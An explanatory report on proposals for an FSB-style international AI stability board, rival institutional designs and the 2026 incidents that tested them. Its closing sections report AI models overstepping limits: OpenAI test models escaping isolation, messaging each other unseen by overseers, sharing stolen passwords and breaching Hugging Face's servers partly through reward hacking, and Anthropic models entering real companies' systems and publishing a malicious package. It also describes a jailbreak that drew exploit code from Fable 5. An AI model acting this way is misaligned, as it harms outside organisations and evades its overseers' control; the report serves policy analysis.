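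Finally, Bremmer and Suleyman argued that governance should be targeted, with different tools for different risks. Privacy might call for limits on data collection, while the danger of weapons might call for controls on chip sales. Voluntary guidance would be enough in some areas, but governments would need strict enforcement in others. To choose the right tools, regulators would need skilled staff and direct access to important models.

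These principles can conflict. A rule that must cover every country and every stage of production requires a lot of negotiation, especially if companies and unions take part, and governments will be reluctant to reopen it each time the technology changes. The FSB can revise its standards quickly partly because they are not binding. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted rules to be both flexible and inescapable, but did not explain which should take priority when an institution cannot have both.

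### Three regimes

Bremmer and Suleyman called for at least three institutions, each modelled on an existing one. The table also draws on Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), a summary published the same month.

| Regime | Model | Who takes part | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental panel on AI | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Independent scientists, under the UN | Report regularly on the state of AI, its risks and possible policies |
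| Arms-control-style regime | US–Soviet cooperation in the Cold War | The United States, China and their largest technology companies | Monitor chips and data centres; stop dangerous systems from spreading |
| Geotechnology Stability Board | FSB | National authorities, standard-setters and technology companies | Find weaknesses, coordinate national action and respond to crises |

The scientific panel would give negotiators an agreed account of the facts. It would assess what AI can do, forecast scenarios and consider technical solutions without taking any government's side. Bremmer and Suleyman thought governments could not make effective policy while they disagreed about what AI was and what harm it could cause.

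Bremmer and Suleyman proposed the arms-control-style regime even though, in the same essay, they called the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons out of date. Private companies own the models, and anyone with a copy can share it. But training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors could count. Bremmer and Suleyman suggested that a third party might propose and police limits on these inputs. Such limits could slow the creation of the most powerful models but would do little about a finished model that is already spreading, which would be the Geotechnology Stability Board's job.

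Rivalry between the United States and China is a problem for all three institutions. Bremmer argued that the two countries cooperate in the FSB because both would be badly hurt by a collapse of global finance. In AI, he and Suleyman acknowledged, each government feared the other's lead more than the technology itself. Bremmer and Suleyman therefore looked for dangers that both governments would want to prevent, such as an open-source model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, or a future AI system that copies itself out of human control.

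### The Geotechnology Stability Board

Bremmer and Suleyman described the board in a few paragraphs. It would be a technocratic body, supported by governments, national regulators and international standard-setters, that would "engage directly with the private sector". That phrase alone could mean only meetings like those the FSB already holds with banks, but in his video Bremmer described the board as a group of "both national and technology actors" that would respond to disruptions together. He also said that companies would not get equal votes. Neither he nor Suleyman specified which countries or companies would join, how the board would vote or who would pay for it.

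Before a crisis, the board would look for weaknesses that could affect many countries, pool expertise and coordinate how national and international authorities respond. It would also try to stop companies from moving their legal home to wherever the rules are weakest.

During a crisis, the board's purpose would be to reduce contagion. If someone uploaded an open-source model that gave reliable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, for example, Bremmer and Suleyman wanted the board to have clear authority to take it down or to direct national authorities to do so. They accepted that this meant some online censorship. They also suggested that the United States and China might cooperate against the spread of dangerous systems with "interventionist cybertools", which presumably means disabling or deleting copies on other people's computers.

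Bremmer and Suleyman borrowed the FSB's structure but added the power to give orders to national authorities, which the FSB has never had. Governments would need a treaty or new national laws to create that power.

A takedown might also come too late. If 10,000 people have downloaded the model before the board acts, any one of them can put it back online. Llama-1 had shown how fast copies could spread. The board could do more before release, for example by asking developers to test a model and hold it back if it is dangerous. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted safety testing and licensing, but they listed them among the other rules that governments would need, not as part of the board's work.

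### AI companies as systemically important banks

Bremmer and Suleyman justified the board's close ties with companies by arguing that large technology companies help to maintain geopolitical stability just as systemically important banks help to maintain financial stability. The board would recognise some companies as systemically important and have a single, direct line to them. Bremmer and Suleyman expected this to improve enforcement and crisis management without holding back start-ups.

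A bank on the FSB's list takes on obligations, such as holding extra capital and planning for its own winding-up, but gets no place in the Plenary. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed no score or threshold for AI companies and no equivalent of the capital surcharge. A company on their list would gain regular contact with the world's main AI authority, and its duties would depend on rules that did not yet exist.

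A bank is listed as systemically important because its failure would harm others. An AI company could cause similar harm if hospitals and payment systems relied on its model and the model suddenly stopped working. It could also cause harm while doing well, by releasing a model that criminals find useful. An AI stability board might need a separate list for each danger, since a company with few customers could still release a dangerous model.

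A developer's size is an especially poor guide to the danger that most worried Bremmer and Suleyman. If a single breakout model from any developer could cause enormous damage, the most dangerous developer may be one that nobody has listed. Bank regulators faced a similar problem when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

### Does control of AI earn a company a seat?

Eurasia Group described macroprudential governance as bringing together regulators and private actors, largely "above" ordinary politics. This makes a seat for companies sound like normal practice in finance. In fact the FSB consults banks but has none as members. The case for seating AI companies has to rest on something special about AI. Bremmer and Suleyman's argument can be set out like this:

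1. A few companies control what advanced AI models can do and who can use them.
2. Governments do not understand the technology well enough to regulate it without these companies.
3. Rules for a technology fail if the people who control it have no part in making them.
4. Therefore AI companies should take part in making the rules and should sign international agreements on AI.

The first premise was a fair description of the Western industry in 2023, although Bremmer and Suleyman thought the companies might lose this control as open-source models improved. If they do, the argument for giving those companies a seat weakens.

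Governments can narrow the gap described in the second premise by hiring experts, testing models themselves and requiring companies to hand over information. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted regulators to have direct access to important models and the staff to examine them. Governments that follow this advice will depend less on the companies' explanations.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which combines two ideas. Rules must bind the companies that control the technology, and regulators must learn from those companies. Neither idea requires the companies to help decide the rules. Bank supervisors have detailed private information about the largest banks because the banks must report it. Drug regulators demand trial data because companies know more about their new medicines than any official does. By the same reasoning, control of AI would justify requiring companies to disclose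 information and obey the rules, and giving them a right to be heard before governments adopt the rules.

A better argument for giving companies a seat concerns enforcement across borders. Suppose a government signs an AI agreement and its largest developer then moves to a country that has not signed. The government's promise no longer covers the developer, but the developer's own signature might, as long as some court or regulator is willing to enforce it. This is a reason to have companies sign agreements, but not to let them vote on the terms.

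Emergencies are another reason to include developers. If a model turns out to be helping attackers, its developer can switch off access within minutes, while officials may need days to find the right person to call. Developers should therefore be on the board's crisis team, though governments alone could set the board's standards.

Bremmer and Suleyman also thought that involving companies early would avoid a pattern seen with earlier technologies, in which governments left companies alone until they went too far and then reacted harshly. The experience of banking could support or undercut this view. Banks had no vote on Basel III, and American regulators failed to win support for their proposal to complete it. If banks had taken part in the decision, they might have accepted the result or weakened it earlier and in private.

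Bremmer and Suleyman also acknowledged in the essay that companies may lack the legitimacy that governments get from elections or from providing public services. They warned governments to guard against regulatory capture, a danger that critics raised again when an industry-funded standards body was proposed in 2026. Bremmer added, in GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it’s too late?*, that private businesses had little incentive to regulate themselves. If he is right, that is a strong reason to bind companies to rules, but it does little to support letting them help write those rules.

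Suleyman also had a personal interest in the question, because he was telling governments that they could not manage without AI companies while running one that might have received a seat. The essay mentions that his company, Inflection AI, was one of seven developers that made voluntary safety pledges in July 2023. The argument has to be judged on its merits, but the premise that governments cannot understand AI by themselves needs independent evidence.

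### Replies and later statements

One World Trust, a British group that works on global governance, wrote the most detailed published reply, *Beyond the Paradox*, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The group supported all three regimes and said that the board held great promise, especially in a crisis. It also accepted the five principles and added that institutions should be fair, so that poorer countries get access to AI and help in building expertise.

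One World Trust's objections were about how the institutions would work. It argued that inviting companies could give them undue influence, and that Bremmer and Suleyman had no detailed plan to keep the new bodies independent of companies or governments. Their proposals also lacked an overarching convention to connect the three regimes, such as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which states common aims, sets out commitments and creates institutions to carry them out. Without one, the group found it unclear how Bremmer and Suleyman could achieve governance with no gaps. It also thought that they had paid too little attention to Russia and to outliers such as North Korea.

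One World Trust also wanted governments to be able to halt AI development. It argued that responding to crises might not be enough as AI advanced, and that governments should consider a world federal government, though it admitted this was a distant prospect. A world government would solve the enforcement problem in theory, but governments are very unlikely to accept it when they will not accept even a binding financial regulator. The convention is more practical, though it would take years to negotiate.

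Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) soon repeated the five principles in *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, an article in an IMF magazine. They asked governments to make companies parties to international agreements, a step they called close to unprecedented. They presented the principles as a starting point for building institutions and did not mention the Geotechnology Stability Board.

Three years later Bremmer still described technology companies as "functional sovereigns", but he had become gloomier about governments (GZERO Media, *AI governance at a crossroads*). At the World Economic Forum in January 2026 he warned that the United States and China might face an AI version of the Cuban missile crisis (GZERO Media, *Will AI change the balance of power in the world?*, 2026). In August he examined why AI had become so politically charged in America and why almost nobody was governing it (GZERO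 Media, *Lack of AI governance is a real threat*, 2026).

The 2023 essay had treated a pause as unacceptable to both Washington and Beijing, and Bremmer still saw this obstacle in 2026. In GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026), his account of the UN General Assembly in September, he said that the United States and China had discussed a bilateral channel on AI but that neither was willing to slow down. He expected a major crisis before any meaningful response. In GZERO Media's *The real risk of AI is how humans use it*, from the same month, he said the danger lay in the decisions of governments and companies, not in the technology itself. GZERO Media, which Bremmer founded, produces that interview series in partnership with Microsoft.

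Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, defended regulation in a CNBC interview in September 2026. Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident* reports that he said people trust existing products because standards bodies have examined them with the help of industry, the public, consumer protection groups and Congress. His remarks describe a domestic process in which companies are one of several participants, a more modest arrangement than companies signing international agreements alongside states.

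The journalist Evan Solomon hosted GZERO Media's *Artificial intelligence new rules*, a 2023 podcast in which he interviewed Bremmer and Suleyman about their essay. Solomon is now Canada's AI minister, and according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026), he is urging other countries to set up a global technology stability board modelled on the FSB.

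## Rival designs and new public bodies, 2023 to early 2026

The Geotechnology Stability Board had many rivals. In their review *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) found 49 proposals for new international bodies on AI. Few were modelled on financial institutions, while many copied the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change or large scientific laboratories. Researchers soon began to compare the proposals by the work each body would do.

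### What an international body could do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identified eight functions that international bodies could perform. Four concern science and technology: researching safety, building agreement about risks and opportunities, developing frontier models, and giving more people access to them. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper then grouped these functions into four possible institutions.

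| Institution | Main work | Existing models | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build agreement among experts | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research on future risks; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | Aviation and nuclear agencies, FATF | Standards may lag behind AI; countries may not join |
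| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop models and share them with countries that lack them | Vaccine partnerships, nuclear fuel bank | Sharing powerful models can spread dangerous abilities |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out safety research on a large scale | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Companies may refuse access; researchers would leave the companies that build the models |

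A finance-style board would combine the Commission's risk assessments with the Governance Organization's standards, because the FSB does both in finance. Ho and colleagues took their own financial example from the FATF, whose standards many countries outside its full membership adopt because they think it is in their interest to do so. The eight functions do not include emergency response, one of the main jobs Bremmer and Suleyman gave their board.

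Several co-authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, two companies that such institutions would oversee, but they were frank about the weaknesses of all four designs.

Maas and Villalobos did treat emergencies separately. They sorted the proposals into seven models: bodies that build scientific agreement, build political agreement, coordinate regulation, enforce standards or bans, preserve stability and respond to emergencies, carry out joint research, or distribute benefits. They put both the FSB and the Geotechnology Stability Board in the group for stability and emergencies. This group had attracted little criticism because it contained few proposals, but Maas and Villalobos suggested that an international body might coordinate far too slowly to stop a dangerous AI system already in use.

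This objection applies to the takedown power in Bremmer and Suleyman's plan. It applies less to the FSB's ordinary work, which is mostly coordinating regulation before a crisis. Maas and Villalobos put that function in a different group. A board that had already agreed with developers on when and how to withdraw a model would not have to negotiate while the model was spreading.

A third comparison, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, starts from the view that no single body can do everything. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge, like the mixture of treaties, scientific panels, funds and clubs that deals with climate change. Carnegie expected AI governance to develop the same way and wanted governments to plan for it. It gave the complex four functions: building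 scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security.

The think tank recommended that a scientific body scan for new dangers and alert governments in real time, as the FSB does in finance. It also saw the FATF as proof that a small club can raise standards worldwide. The G7 founded the FATF in 1989, and banks tend to reduce their business with countries on its blacklist. A similar club for AI could rate countries and so discourage companies from operating where the rules are weak.

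The practical case for overlapping bodies is that governments can start without a treaty and choose different members for different problems. They could include China in talks on scientific risk but not in a club of democracies that sets rules on surveillance. The Carnegie Endowment admitted that the result could be incoherent, with gaps, duplicated work and governments choosing whichever forum they like best. China, for example, proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025.

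The think tank blamed much of this danger on the lack of a "high-level conductor". The FSB does a similar job in finance, since the Basel Committee and other standard-setters sit in its Plenary alongside governments. An AI stability board could therefore be more useful as the coordinator of a regime complex than as another member, provided the other bodies agreed to attend.

The Carnegie Endowment also described a precedent for giving companies votes. In the International Labour Organization (ILO), each country sends two government delegates, one employer and one worker to the annual conference. Unlike in Bremmer and Suleyman's plan, employers in the ILO face workers, who have opposing interests and an equal number of votes. On an AI board with seats for developers, someone would have to speak for the people AI might harm, and it is not obvious who could represent them as clearly as unions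 represent workers.

### Inspectors, scientists and a shared laboratory

In spring 2023 the OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The body would inspect systems, require audits and restrict the use of dangerous models. Many later proposals followed the same pattern.

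An inspectorate can catch governments that cheat, which a finance-style board cannot do. The FSB relies on its members to report honestly, and this works fairly well when a country that breaks the rules mainly endangers its own banks. If a government believes that secret AI development could give it a military advantage, criticism from other finance ministries will not change its mind, and its rivals will hesitate to restrain themselves. Inspectors could reassure both sides by monitoring the large data centres that frontier training requires.

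The IAEA can also offer benefits in return for inspection, since countries that give up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 get help with civilian nuclear energy. An AI agency could similarly offer models or computing power to countries that accept inspection.

However, inspection requires a treaty, and treaties that allow inspectors into sensitive sites are hard to negotiate. Governments struggled over verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention and never agreed on it for the Biological Weapons Convention. The IAEA gained its powers slowly. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards rules in 1961, took on its main role under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and obtained stronger inspection powers only in 1997.

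Falling costs also make inspection harder. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and inspectors would have to watch far more places. They could still find the largest current projects, but not everyone repeating what the largest projects had done a few years earlier.

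Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a compromise in which an international body would certify countries' regulation rather than their data centres, and members would restrict trade with countries that fail certification.

A panel modelled on the IPCC would require much less of governments. The IPCC assesses research on climate change without telling its 195 member countries what to do about it. Countries that disagree about regulation can still join, and an agreed account of the facts makes later negotiations easier. In October 2023 Bremmer and Suleyman joined Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, and others to recommend such a panel for AI. Their *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) developed one of the three regimes in the Foreign Affairs essay separately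 from the other two.

The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete each full assessment. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent one, drawing on 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI is much thinner, and much of the best evidence belongs to companies that don't have to publish it. The IPCC also followed nearly two decades of international assessments. A panel on AI would have to work faster with weaker evidence, and its members might disagree publicly about the risks instead of reaching a consensus.

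The third alternative is a joint laboratory, like CERN or the fusion project ITER. Its supporters point out that governments cannot enforce a safety standard until someone knows how to measure safety and build a model that meets the standard. This knowledge helps everyone, including competitors, so each company has reason to spend too little on it. A public laboratory with its own computing power would also weaken one of Bremmer and Suleyman's arguments for giving companies a seat, that governments cannot understand AI without them.

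Designs for such a laboratory vary widely. Ho and colleagues wanted one that would study safety using models borrowed from developers. LAION, an open-source AI group, wanted a public facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. The proposed Multilateral AGI Consortium would develop the most advanced AI in a single secure laboratory and forbid everyone else in the world to train models above a set size.

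A laboratory might take safety researchers away from the companies where they can study the newest models. Companies might also refuse to share those models, because anyone with deep access could copy them. Critics add that a project like CERN or the wartime Manhattan Project needs a clear goal, but researchers disagree about what would make an AI system safe.

An AI stability board has two advantages over these alternatives. Ministers and regulators could set one up without a treaty, and its members would have the authority to act at home on what they learned. But it would have no way to detect cheating, and it would depend on its members for facts and tests. In 2023 almost no government could supply these for AI, so the public testing institutes founded later that year are very important to the case for a board.

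### The UN advisory body

Bremmer soon had a chance to argue for his idea inside the UN. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months. According to the UN, its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. They included Bremmer, several academics and officials, and executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

On 21 December, the UN (2023) launched the interim report of its AI Advisory Body, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023). The report lists seven functions for international governance, ordered from the softest to the "hardest". The sixth is to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses. To illustrate this function, the report recommends "a techno-prudential model", similar to the macroprudential framework in central banking, that would bring together national frameworks and protect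 global stability against AI risks. It adds that the model must rest on human rights, a condition that Bremmer and Suleyman had not stressed.

This was the closest that the idea had come to official endorsement, but the members gave it only a single paragraph and offered the model as an example that "may help". They had reviewed the FSB and the FATF along with nuclear, aviation, shipping, labour and climate bodies, and concluded that AI involved too many interests and uses for governments to copy any one of them exactly. Instead, they drew lessons from each group, and looked to the FSB and the FATF for how to deal with systemic risks.

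The UN AI Advisory Body also estimated how long governments would need to establish each kind of work:

- six to 12 months for scientific assessment and scanning for risks;
- 12 to 24 months for setting standards;
- 24 to 36 months for negotiating norms and treaties;
- more than 36 months for enforcement, for verification, and for "stabilization and response", which included a shared emergency capacity and off-switches.

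On this timetable, the emergency functions of a stability board would not have existed before December 2026 even if governments had started at once.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN AI Advisory Body's final report of September 2024, recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for standards, a network and a fund to help poorer countries, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The panel would publish a yearly survey of AI's abilities and risks, with extra reports when new dangers emerged. The dialogue would let countries voluntarily share information about AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

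The members kept the softer parts of a stability board, namely shared assessment, discussion of standards and voluntary incident reporting. They left out monitoring, accountability, crisis response and enforcement because people they consulted said these would need treaty obligations first, and that the case for an agency with such powers had not yet been made. Governments showed little interest in an expensive new organisation, though some of the people consulted wanted a body with "muscle and teeth".

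The feedback about treaties treated several functions as needing one, though only some do. Inspecting a data centre without a government's consent certainly requires binding law. But FSB members have reviewed one another's regulation for years under a non-binding charter, and officials can agree on whom to call in an emergency without parliamentary approval. The consultations may have shown that governments did not want these functions in 2024, which is a different obstacle from the lack of a treaty.

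Representation was a stronger reason for working through the UN. The UN AI Advisory Body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that the G7 countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. A board based on the G20 would leave out most of those countries too, as the FSB does.

### What governments and companies built

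Governments did create new bodies in these years, and some of them do a good deal of what the researchers had recommended.

The AI safety institutes came first. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and the EU followed with institutes or offices. Their staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, including before release when developers allow it. They also develop better tests. The British institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on agreements with the companies.

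In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco, to compare methods and run tests together. The network was still active in early 2026, but its members had changed their emphasis. In 2025 the British institute replaced "safety" in its name with "security", and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China, the second-largest developer of frontier models, has not joined.

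In July 2026 the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, noted that institutes still took very different forms. Some belong to governments, while others are independent or attached to universities. It warned that governments, companies and researchers were developing separate methods, which makes their results hard to compare. The FSB would have the same problem if each bank supervisor defined capital differently.

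The International AI Safety Report also began at Bletchley, where 28 countries agreed to commission it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of Ho's co-authors, chairs the project. An expert group nominated by governments advises the writers. Governments do not negotiate the text line by line, as they do for the IPCC's summaries, so the report is much faster to produce. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The writers summarise published evidence and have no special access to what companies know. The Carnegie Endowment examined the project in 2024 and found that it had no set procedures or permanent staff structure.

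The UN's two main additions come from the advisory body's final report. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), co-written with Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, describes the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026. Representatives of 170 countries attended, along with companies and civil society groups, and the panel presented its first assessment. The next session is due in May 2027.

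Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, and Bogantes Zamora were pleased with the turnout but criticized the design because the panel's scientists and the Dialogue's diplomats work separately, with no formal way for the evidence to reach the negotiations. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also asked for a trust fund so that poorer countries can afford to take part.

Before any of these, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and safety practices, and in March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models. The member companies still pay for the Forum and decide its work. Governments have no seats, and the Forum cannot compel its members to do anything and has no authority over developers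 that have not joined.

The FSB, an existing body, has also begun to work on AI. In October 2025 it published indicators to help financial authorities monitor how much banks and other firms rely on outside AI providers. They cover how critical a provider's services are, how concentrated the market is, and how easily customers could switch. Similar criteria determine which banks are listed as systemically important. The FSB also promised to help countries align their definitions. But it considers AI only where it affects finance, so it would not examine a model that endangered hospitals or helped someone make a weapon.

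### Who does the work of a stability board?

A board modelled on the FSB would have five main functions in AI. The table shows who performed them by the middle of 2026.

| Function | Who does some of it | What nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assessment | International AI Safety Report, UN panel, FSB for finance | Assess current weaknesses from confidential company data and take the findings to officials who can act |
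| Standards | International standards organisations, safety institutes, G7, companies | Set common limits for when a model is too dangerous to release |
| Peer review | Nobody | Check how well governments supervise AI developers |
| Incident reporting | Some national and EU authorities, companies among themselves | Collect comparable reports from many countries |
| Crisis coordination | Individual developers and governments | Bring the affected governments and developers together under an agreed plan |

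Shared assessment is the best-covered function, so another general report from a new board would add little. The existing reports summarise what scientists know about AI as a whole. The FSB's committee on vulnerabilities, by comparison, can draw on supervisors' inside knowledge of banks and report directly to central bankers and regulators. No AI body does both. The safety institutes have some access to models but do not report to an international body that can act. The UN panel has an audience of 170 countries but no right to see a model.

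The UN AI Advisory Body counted 117 AI standards from the main international organisations by June 2024, up from 58 in 2022, but found that common terms such as "safety" and "transparency" still had no agreed definitions. Technical experts from rival countries cooperate fairly easily on matters such as file formats or test procedures, but setting a limit on dangerous abilities is harder because it decides which companies may sell their products. In September 2026 Finlay and Bogantes Zamora were still asking for independent tests against agreed thresholds before release. They suggested building on the G7's code of conduct and the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024.

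The clearest gap in AI is peer review, which the FSB and the FATF both carry out. A few large companies have published their own reports on how they follow the G7 code, but no foreign regulator checked these reports. No group of governments regularly examines whether its members' institutes have enough staff, whether developers give them access in time, or whether anyone acts on the results.

Governments could start such reviews without a treaty and without revealing any company's secrets. The Carnegie Endowment pointed to reviews in which even unfriendly countries take part, such as the UN's on human rights, and suggested that the G7 could create a body to assess how countries apply its code. Without agreed standards to measure countries against, the first reviews would be limited to basic questions about staff, budgets and legal powers.

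AI incident reporting is fragmented. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tracks incidents that appear in the news, so it misses those that companies keep quiet. The Atlantic Council concluded that people report AI incidents "inconsistently, if at all", and that without shared categories nobody can compare risks between countries. Sharing incident reports under the UN Dialogue would be voluntary and would cover only incidents that had already overwhelmed a government.

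An AI board with no comparable record of failures would have to argue from anecdotes in the rest of its work. The FSB's long struggle to collect data on securities financing suggests that governments would be slow to close this gap.

Nobody coordinates the response to an AI crisis that crosses borders. If the British institute discovered that a released model could help amateurs break into power stations, it would contact the developer, which could block such requests or withdraw the model. The developer might warn its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, in case their models had the same weakness, and British officials might call colleagues in the network of institutes. But none of them would have a duty to tell the other governments whose power stations were at risk, and there is no agreed plan for who should act if the developer refused to help or if the model was open-source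 and already on thousands of computers.

A duty to warn would be the simplest part to fix. Maas and Villalobos pointed to two examples that AI researchers had overlooked, the World Health Organization's system for declaring international health emergencies and the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Governments adopted the convention in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union admitted only after Swedish nuclear workers had detected the radiation.

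## Does AI create systemic risk? Incidents and warnings of 2026

Every proposal for an AI stability board assumes that AI can endanger a whole system, as banks did in 2008. Until 2026, supporters relied mostly on imagined cases, such as a leaked model that helps someone make a pathogen. That year, an order from the US government made two of the world's most capable models unavailable for more than two weeks. Several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and the chair of the FSB warned the G20 about frontier AI.

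### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

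The order followed a report by Amazon researchers of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop almost all releases of new frontier models.

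The department lifted its controls in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often.

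The department had told Anthropic in a private letter that it needed an export licence. Such letters are common, but they usually concern particular foreign buyers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, and the government did not publish it. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

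The withdrawal probably did little economic damage. Forrester's *Total Recall*, an analysis for business customers, attributes this to timing, because the model was three days old and most companies had not yet built it into their products. The same order a year later could have stopped work at many firms at once. Forrester advised firms to treat dependence on any single frontier model as a business continuity risk, and warned that moving to a European or Chinese supplier would only expose them to a different government.

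An AI stability board modeled on the FSB could have given both sides an agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. It could also have required the US government to warn the other governments whose companies were about to lose access, though it could not have overruled the Commerce Department.

### Models that broke into outside systems

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and data. The models were taking a test of hacking ability and broke in to look for the answers. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do.

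In August, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. From May, copies of the model working on separate tasks left one another messages on an internal server, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a server breakdown in July did not understand the significance of the messages. They rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests. Within days the copies were exchanging messages again and sharing stolen passwords. They entered Hugging Face's systems around 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion.

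Some of the test's tasks may have had no solution. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the copies discussed in their messages. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in ways its developers did not intend.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and describes three cases of Claude models entering real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth case in August, then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The same outside company had built all the tests involved. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

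In one case the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model took that company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security firm's database. A third model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the break-ins.

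Public testers had similar trouble. The British AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test. OpenAI also reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had set up a server outside the limits of one of the institute's tests, though the setup did not work and did no known damage. Meta also disclosed a case.

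### Engineering failures?

A sceptic can argue that these were ordinary engineering failures. Companies gave hacking tools to systems trained to hack, told them to break into something, and failed to contain them. Anthropic took nearly this position in July, when it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had not been pursuing goals of their own. On this view, the remedy is better isolation and monitoring, which a company can arrange without an international board.

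In September, Anthropic revised its explanation of the Mythos 5 case after rerunning it from various points and changing the evidence the model received. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task's history were much more likely to conclude that the internet was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards interpretations that let it continue, and that the July report had relied too much on the model's own explanations. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

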